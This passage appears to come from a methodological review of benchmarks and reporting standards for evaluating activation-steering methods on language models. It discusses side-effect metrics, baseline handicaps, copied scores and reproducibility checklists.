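*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, tests whether steering has side effects on safety. The researchers steered three models to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effect on other behaviours, including sycophancy, moral judgment and political views. The five methods use the same data splits and differ in how they compute and apply the steering direction. Prompting was not one of the methods, so the results do not show whether a prompt would have had fewer side effects.

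For each dataset with a score y before steering and y′ after it, the intended effect is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

For side effects, the benchmark takes the typical size of the changes on all other behaviours:

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 on the target counts as an effectiveness of 0.5. If two other behaviours change by +0.10 and −0.10, entanglement is 0.10, because squaring the changes removes their signs. An accidental improvement therefore raises entanglement as much as an equal decline.

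Steering worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy by up to 76%. Steering against refusal cut accuracy on moral judgments by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

The benchmark compares methods by the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, and their ranking depends on the model. For hallucination, ACE had the best ratio on Qwen-2.5-7B but a negative ratio on Gemma-2-2B, meaning it made hallucination worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that adds the main direction of variation in the activations had the best ratio. Rankings were fairly stable within the Qwen family from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so a smaller model from the same family seems to be a better guide for predicting rankings than a similar-sized model from another family.

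By default, the benchmark discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, the methods were at least as effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement (side effects on other behaviors) often more than doubled. Steering only when the prompt resembles the target cases kept much of the extra effect with fewer side effects, except for bias. A published effect size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much change on ordinary instructions the search for settings allowed.

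### One strength for every condition

SteerScope varies the strength of each method, while Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fix it in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, reasoning that a deployed system will not adjust its steering for every new kind of prompt. They choose one strength per method using separate calibration questions and keep it for all later tests. They then apply three pass-or-fail gates: the method must control the behaviour, preserve performance on general benchmarks and keep working when the prompt changes.

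On clean two-choice questions, the best method depends on both the model and the behaviour. On Gemma-7B, CAA beat ITI on hallucination (88% to 78% accuracy), but ITI beat CAA on refusal (74% to 54%). On Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA left hallucination accuracy at 58%, while ITI raised it to 70%. Every accuracy is an even percentage, which suggests that each behaviour was tested on 50 questions. With so few questions, smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

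For refusal, Ding and colleagues tested CAA and ITI on four models against all three gates. All eight combinations failed the first gate, even though steering raised accuracy in every case, by up to 42 points. That gate requires a high final score, a large enough improvement and consistent effects all at once, so the result depends on where the team set the thresholds. The definition of consistency is also unclear. The appendix formula gives the variance of right and wrong answers, which would be 0.22 for a model with 66% accuracy, but the results list 0.00 for every unmodified model. The paper also describes consistency as the variance of the change that steering causes, which fits those zeros.

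On all four models, CAA passed the second gate and ITI failed it. The results for the third gate have a problem with the baseline. The score for this gate is the average probability of the desired answer after a change to the prompt, divided by the probability before the change. The worst change in all eight combinations of method and model was rewriting the text in Base64, which encodes it as strings of letters and digits. The table shows the results for CAA.

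| Model | Original prompt | Base64 prompt | Ratio | Third gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | fail |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | pass |

With Base64 prompts, every model scores close to 0.5, as it would by guessing between two answers. The models probably could not read the question, in which case the unmodified models would do no better. Gemma passes only because steering had less effect on it to begin with, so its score had less room to drop. Comparing steered and unmodified models on the same altered prompts would show whether steering failed or the models did not understand the question.

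Adding a role to the prompt lowered the probability of the desired answer on hallucination by 0.11 for CAA and 0.15 for ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On refusal, it raised that probability by 0.11 for CAA and 0.13 for ITI on Llama-2-13B-Chat. These results also lack a comparison with the unmodified model, so the role may have changed the model's answers without affecting the steering.

### Whether a common protocol is fair

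A common protocol removes differences in data and scoring, but it can handicap a method designed for another setting. The size of this handicap depends on what each team tuned and what it held constant.

| Work | Layer | Strength and other settings | Data used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues, DoLa | four ranges | six cutoffs | the test questions |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | all | eight strengths, eight numbers of heads | the test words |
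| Tan and colleagues | one per model, from a full search | slope over seven strengths | validation questions |
| Pres and colleagues, CAA | layer 13 | strength 2 | none; vectors from the original study |
| AxBench | two per model, fixed | best of 14 strengths for each concept | half of the ten instructions |
| SteeringSafety | from 25% to 80% of the model's depth | whole numbers from −3 to 3 | validation data, with a filter for side effects |
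| FaithSteer-BENCH | fixed | one strength per method | calibration questions |
| SteerScope | layer 20 for single-layer methods | all strengths for the trade-off; otherwise one per method | the evaluation questions |

FaithSteer-BENCH is the clearest example of a benchmark that may handicap the methods it reruns. It adds every method's vector to the main activations at a single layer. ITI as published shifts dozens of attention heads, each along its own direction, so the benchmark's version differs in an important way. The benchmark also picks the strength that gives the most control over the behaviour, without considering general performance, which its second gate then tests. A user who cared about both would probably choose a weaker setting.

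In SteeringSafety, the coarse grid of whole-number strengths affects only the three methods that add a vector. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove a direction and need no strength setting. They had the strongest effects on refusal and bias. Their lead may be real, but a finer grid for the other three methods would test this better.

Using the same layer for every method can matter just as much. On the 2B model in AxBench, moving from layer 10 to layer 20 cut the difference-of-means score by 40%, from 0.297 to 0.178. SteerScope uses layer 20 because three of its trained methods were developed there. That choice suits those methods but probably puts some of the others at a disadvantage. Prompting is unaffected because it doesn't require choosing a layer.

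A method's results can also differ greatly between benchmarks. In AxBench, the supervised steering vector scored 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20. In SteerScope, on the same model and layer, it improved the overall score by at least 0.1 and concept expression by 0.71. The data and judging differ, but almost total failure in one benchmark and moderate success in the other suggest that AxBench's training or strength settings did not suit the method. Wu and colleagues also describe the method as hard to use under one of AxBench's constraints.

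These handicaps make the rankings among steering methods uncertain, but they are a weaker explanation for prompting's lead over simple vectors. AxBench selected the strength of each steering method from 14 options per concept and gave prompting a single attempt. Even at its better layer on the 9B model, the difference of means scored 0.322, compared with 1.075 for prompting. A better choice of layer would have to more than triple the score to close that gap. The gap between prompting and the best trained methods is small enough that the prompt, the layer and the weight given to side effects can determine which ranks higher.

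## Proposed reporting standards

A reporting standard requires each team to state its test conditions, so readers can tell which scores are comparable. Each team still chooses those conditions, whereas a common protocol would set them.

### Sun's checklist for truthfulness studies

Sun turns the study's controls into seven requirements. The last column gives an error that each one can catch.

| | Requirement | Error it can catch |
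|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report any overlap between training and test questions, the dataset version and the question identifiers | a high score on questions the method learned from |
| 2 | Use judges from several model families, and report each judge's effect on each label, the agreement between judges and the exact model and run | a gain that appears under only one judge |
| 3 | Try at least two judge prompts on the same stored answers, and keep the prompts | a score that depends on the marking instructions |
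| 4 | Compare with a range of temperatures and nucleus sampling settings, on the same questions and with the same token limit for each pass | a trained method that does no better than a lower temperature |
| 5 | Report length, refusals and leftover commentary separately, with the exact filters and group sizes | a gain that comes from answering more or fewer questions |
| 6 | Give paired intervals from at least 1,000 resamples, the seeds and the planned tests | a gain within the range of chance |
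| 7 | Repeat the evaluation, with at least three seeds where seeds apply, and say what varied and how the code handled failures | a difference that disappears on a second run |

The seventh requirement matters even for a judge run at temperature 0. Seventeen of the self-critique revisions were identical to the first answers, so each new judge marked the same text twice. Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra each changed a label on one of the seventeen.

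Sun's own study does not meet all the listed standards. Its chain-of-thought answers are lost, so a second judge cannot grade them, and its self-critique comparison used unequal token limits.

The list also does not require a team to tune earlier methods as thoroughly as its own, or to say where a baseline score came from. Sun labels the ITI and DoLa baselines as reimplementations, but the introduction cites ITI's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca as a gain in truthfulness, although those are True\*Info scores. The error is harmless for Alpaca because the truthful rate rose by about as much, but it would have been misleading for Vicuna, where the two gains differed by more than ten points.

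### A checklist for steering

A steering vector can raise a test score by making the model give one answer more often, whatever the question. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, propose five checks for this:

1. Apply the vector to every question in tasks where the unmodified model is at least 95% accurate, and confirm that accuracy holds.
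2. Report side effects twice, once with steering restricted to the target cases and once with steering always on.
3. Plot how often the model gives each label before and after steering.
4. Compare the vector with a constant added to the label's logit.
5. If the weights are public, report the cosine similarity between the vector and the directions that raise each label's logit, at every layer.

The main example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was tested on whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. The model always answered that the statement follows, so it scored almost 100% when that was right and zero on contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" given the premise "Alice is married to Bob". Steering only on the contradiction questions raised their accuracy to 100%, which looks like a complete repair.

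In the first check, steering cut accuracy on 500 questions from 99.6% to 40.4% by producing 298 false contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. The vector also had its full effect when Yuan and Vlachos applied it only at the final label, and no effect when they applied it only during the reasoning before that label.

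The choice of strength weakens this result. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without destroying the other answers. Yet their table for always-on steering shows 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength they audited. The claim and the table cannot both be right, and if the table is correct, a weaker vector solved the task without the side effect. The first check should therefore cover a range of strengths, as SteerScope's comparison does.

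Passing the protocol's test would not prove that a vector is a repair, even though the protocol classifies it as one, because a moderate push towards one label can flip uncertain answers while leaving confident ones unchanged.

Checks 3 to 5 need a fixed set of labels, so they suit yes-or-no tests such as POPE, where a constant push towards "Yes" did better than visual contrastive decoding. Open-ended answers have no single label to count, but a team could count refusals and denials instead.

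### The source of every copied number

The most detailed rules for copied scores come from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), a paper outside steering research that describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model. The team tested four of the ten models in its main table and copied the scores for the other six. An appendix gives the reference for every copied score and uses colour to show whether it came from the model's developer, another model's report or a leaderboard.

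Under the proposed standard, researchers look first for a baseline score in the model's own documentation. If the score is missing there, they take it from another model's report or a leaderboard, preferably one with results for several models tested using the same software. A leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner takes precedence over other reports of the same score.

The table includes a score only if its source names the benchmark version and that version matches the one used in the table. This applies even to scores from a model's own developer. For example, versions of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, draw their questions from different periods. Mistral reported 63.6 for one of its models without naming the period, so the table uses 57.9 from another company's report, which does name it.

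The order of preference among sources can change a comparison considerably. On Multi-challenge, a conversation test, GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner, who had changed the judge and 54 questions in February 2026. Rufus-Air scores 65.8, so it leads by 7.5 points using the NVIDIA score and by 20.5 using the leaderboard score. Chang and colleagues use the leaderboard score.

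The team's strict rule covers only the benchmark version. The table keeps win rates that NVIDIA reported without naming the judge or the comparison model. It also keeps scores from a customer-service test whose sources do not specify which model played the customer. When the team changed that model in its own runs, one score moved from 57.0 to 80.7. The team discloses all this in the appendix and warns that the table is not a comparison under a common setup.

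It would make sense for truthfulness papers to apply the rule to the judge too, and to omit any generation score whose judge is unknown. Giving the source of every table cell would also resolve cases such as the contrastive decoding scores that one paper lists under the base model and another lists under the chat model.

### General evaluation standards

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the test conditions for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It specifies the exact prompt, five worked examples per task, the sample of questions, and how to adjust an answer's probability for its length or for how common its wording is. It requires testing each model in two formats, one that scores each answer separately and one that asks for a letter, and keeping the better result.

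They consider a comparison with copied baselines flawed unless the earlier work described its full setup and the new work follows it. For example, Llama-3-8B has published scores of 60.2% and 78.6% on the science test ARC-Challenge, both with 25 worked examples. The scores differ because the first source scored each answer separately and the second asked the model for a letter. The older Llama-2-13B is less than a point behind in the first source and 11 points behind in the second.

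Scores that follow the standard are comparable by design, so copying one is reasonable. But the standard's ten benchmarks don't include TruthfulQA. Keeping the better of two formats would also be a problem in steering research, because the steered and unmodified models could be scored in different formats.

Standards can differ, so authors have to name the one they followed. For MMLU, Gu and colleagues average the scores of the 57 subjects. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) consider it correct to average over all questions, as the official code does, and put the difference between the two results at several percentage points.

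Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers release their evaluation code and prompts, and report how much prompt engineering they did and on which models and test sets. Readers could use the prompt-engineering details to tell whether a prompt was tuned only for the new method. Biderman and colleagues also found no common checklist that ensured evaluations were adequately documented, and called on the field to create one.

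### What shared software can standardise

Biderman and colleagues maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many benchmarks with default settings. It can log every answer and reports standard errors by default. A team that reports the task name and the software version gives others most of what they need to repeat the test.

Naming the evaluation program is not enough, because scores also depend on the prompt format. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in one format and 26.5% in another. The program's defaults may also differ from a benchmark's original procedure, because its maintainers prioritize procedures that developers of large models agree on.

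IBM's AISteer360 does a similar job for steering. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a common interface for methods that change the prompt, weights, activations or decoding. A user can run several methods and the unmodified model on the same questions with the same measures, try a range of strengths and repeat each run.

How well a baseline performs can depend on the range of strengths tested. Miehling and colleagues tested PASTA, which makes a model pay more attention to marked parts of the prompt, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Strengths of about 10 to 15 worked best, and higher ones reduced both instruction-following and answer quality. A paper that compared its own method with PASTA only at strength 30 would therefore be using a weak baseline.

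However, researchers who use shared software still have to choose their data. In IBM's ITI tutorial, the code learns the steering directions from 797 TruthfulQA questions and computes multiple-choice scores on all 817. Even though both steps run correctly, the result breaks Sun's first requirement unless researchers report the overlap.

### Released answers and run records

If a model's answers are stored, another team can score them with a different judge years later without running the model again. The team cannot use them to correct for a different prompt or token limit, because those choices affect the answers themselves.

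*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results. Each file records who ran the test, whether the score came from running it or was taken from a document, how the evaluator accessed the model, the generation settings and what the metric means. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual questions. A steering method's layer and strength would probably have to go in the field for additional details.

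To test the format, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the official records for a Pythia model contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced text, including some correct answers. On another test, the same recipe had resulted in different questions, so the scores were not comparable. Neither problem would have been visible from average scores alone. The cause of a difference is not always clear from the records, especially when they omit details of how the model was served.

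### Two table entries filled in

The next table gives two examples of a complete entry for an ITI baseline, one per column. The first is for IBM's own run, and the second is for a team that copies Sun's ITI score. The intervals treat the steered and unmodified scores as independent because neither source gives the wins and losses.

| Field | ITI, new run | ITI, copied |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | IBM's run with AISteer360's reimplementation; software version not stated | copied from Sun, who reimplemented ITI |
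| Model | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Method settings | 48 heads, strength 15, applied after the prompt; defaults from the ITI paper | strength 1.0, best of four; number of heads not stated |
| Questions used for learning | 797 from TruthfulQA | none from TruthfulQA, according to the table caption |
| Questions scored | all 817, including those 797 | the first 100 |
| Prompt | instruction to answer only if certain; no examples | wording not stated |
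| Decoding | none; the model scores listed answers | greedy for the baseline; not stated for ITI |
| Measure | MC1, averaging log-probabilities per token | answers both truthful and informative |
| Judge | none | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Unmodified model, same source | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| With ITI | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| Gain and 95% interval | +6.5 (+2.0 to +11.0) | −2.0 (−15.7 to +11.7) |
| Results for each question | computed in the run, not printed | not listed for ITI |

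A team that ran ITI's original code would name the repository and the exact version as the origin.

An ordinary results table would give only "ITI" and 34.0% or 56.0%. The extra fields are useful even when comparing results on the same model. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found a multiple-choice gain of only 0.2 points after learning from about 5% of the questions, while IBM found a gain of 6.5 points. The overlap between IBM's training and test questions could explain the difference, as could its prompt or its averaging per token. Repeating IBM's run with half of the questions held out would show how much the overlap contributes.

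### The cost of rerunning, and a minimum without it

Evaluating a small model takes little computing. IBM scored all 817 questions in 2 minutes 51 seconds without steering and 3 minutes 20 seconds with ITI, excluding probe training. Sun estimates that DoLa takes about 1.3 times as much computing as greedy decoding, and self-critique twice as much. Marking both a method's answers and the baseline's with a new judge takes 1,634 verdicts.

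Staff time can cost more. Biderman and colleagues report that no benchmark is trivial to implement with confidence, and old code may not run on new models. Large-scale reruns are also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even excluding agents, repeated runs and human labelling.

A team that cannot rerun an earlier method can usually still run the unmodified model, which needs none of the old method's code. A reasonable minimum would then be to:

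1. mark the score as copied and name its source;
2. print the unmodified model's score from the same source, and calculate the earlier method's gain from that pair;
3. give the dataset version, prompt, decoding settings and judge, write "not stated" where the source is silent, and leave the score out if the version or judge is unknown;
4. run the unmodified model under the source's conditions as far as possible, and avoid ranking the methods if its score does not match.

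The second step would have corrected the inflated gain that DoLa's results imply for ITI. These steps prevent a difference between two baselines from being counted as part of a gain, but they do not produce a matched comparison.

### Use so far, and effects on conclusions

Records that Batzner and colleagues collected across 31 reporting formats suggest that many evaluations omit basic settings. With each format weighted equally, an average of 23% of results include the temperature and 23% include the token limit. These are general evaluations, so the rates for steering papers may differ. Reporting seems better among users of the Evaluation Harness, where Biderman and colleagues describe naming the task and version as a de facto standard.

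Most of the evidence that such checks change conclusions comes from the people who propose them. In Sun's study, the gain from self-critique held under a second judge family but reversed under a third. With their first check, Yuan and Vlachos found that an apparent repair was a label bias, at least at the strength they used. An independent team could apply both checklists to a random sample of published steering papers and count how many conclusions change.

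*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) is an example of fuller reporting on TruthfulQA. It tests a system in which several small models answer a question and criticise one another's answers. Kumar says that the release includes the code, prompts, question identifiers and a record of every model call, and that the analysis uses paired tests with a correction for multiple comparisons.

Those records would show whether Kumar's paired test used all 817 questions. The system scores 76.2% on that set, compared with 62.8% for a single model, and the test statistic is 24.7. Together, these figures imply that the two disagreed on about 485 questions, although they would be expected to disagree on only about 354 even if their errors were unrelated. The test may instead have used the 500 questions Kumar used to measure speed, for which the same statistic would imply a more plausible 180 or so disagreements.
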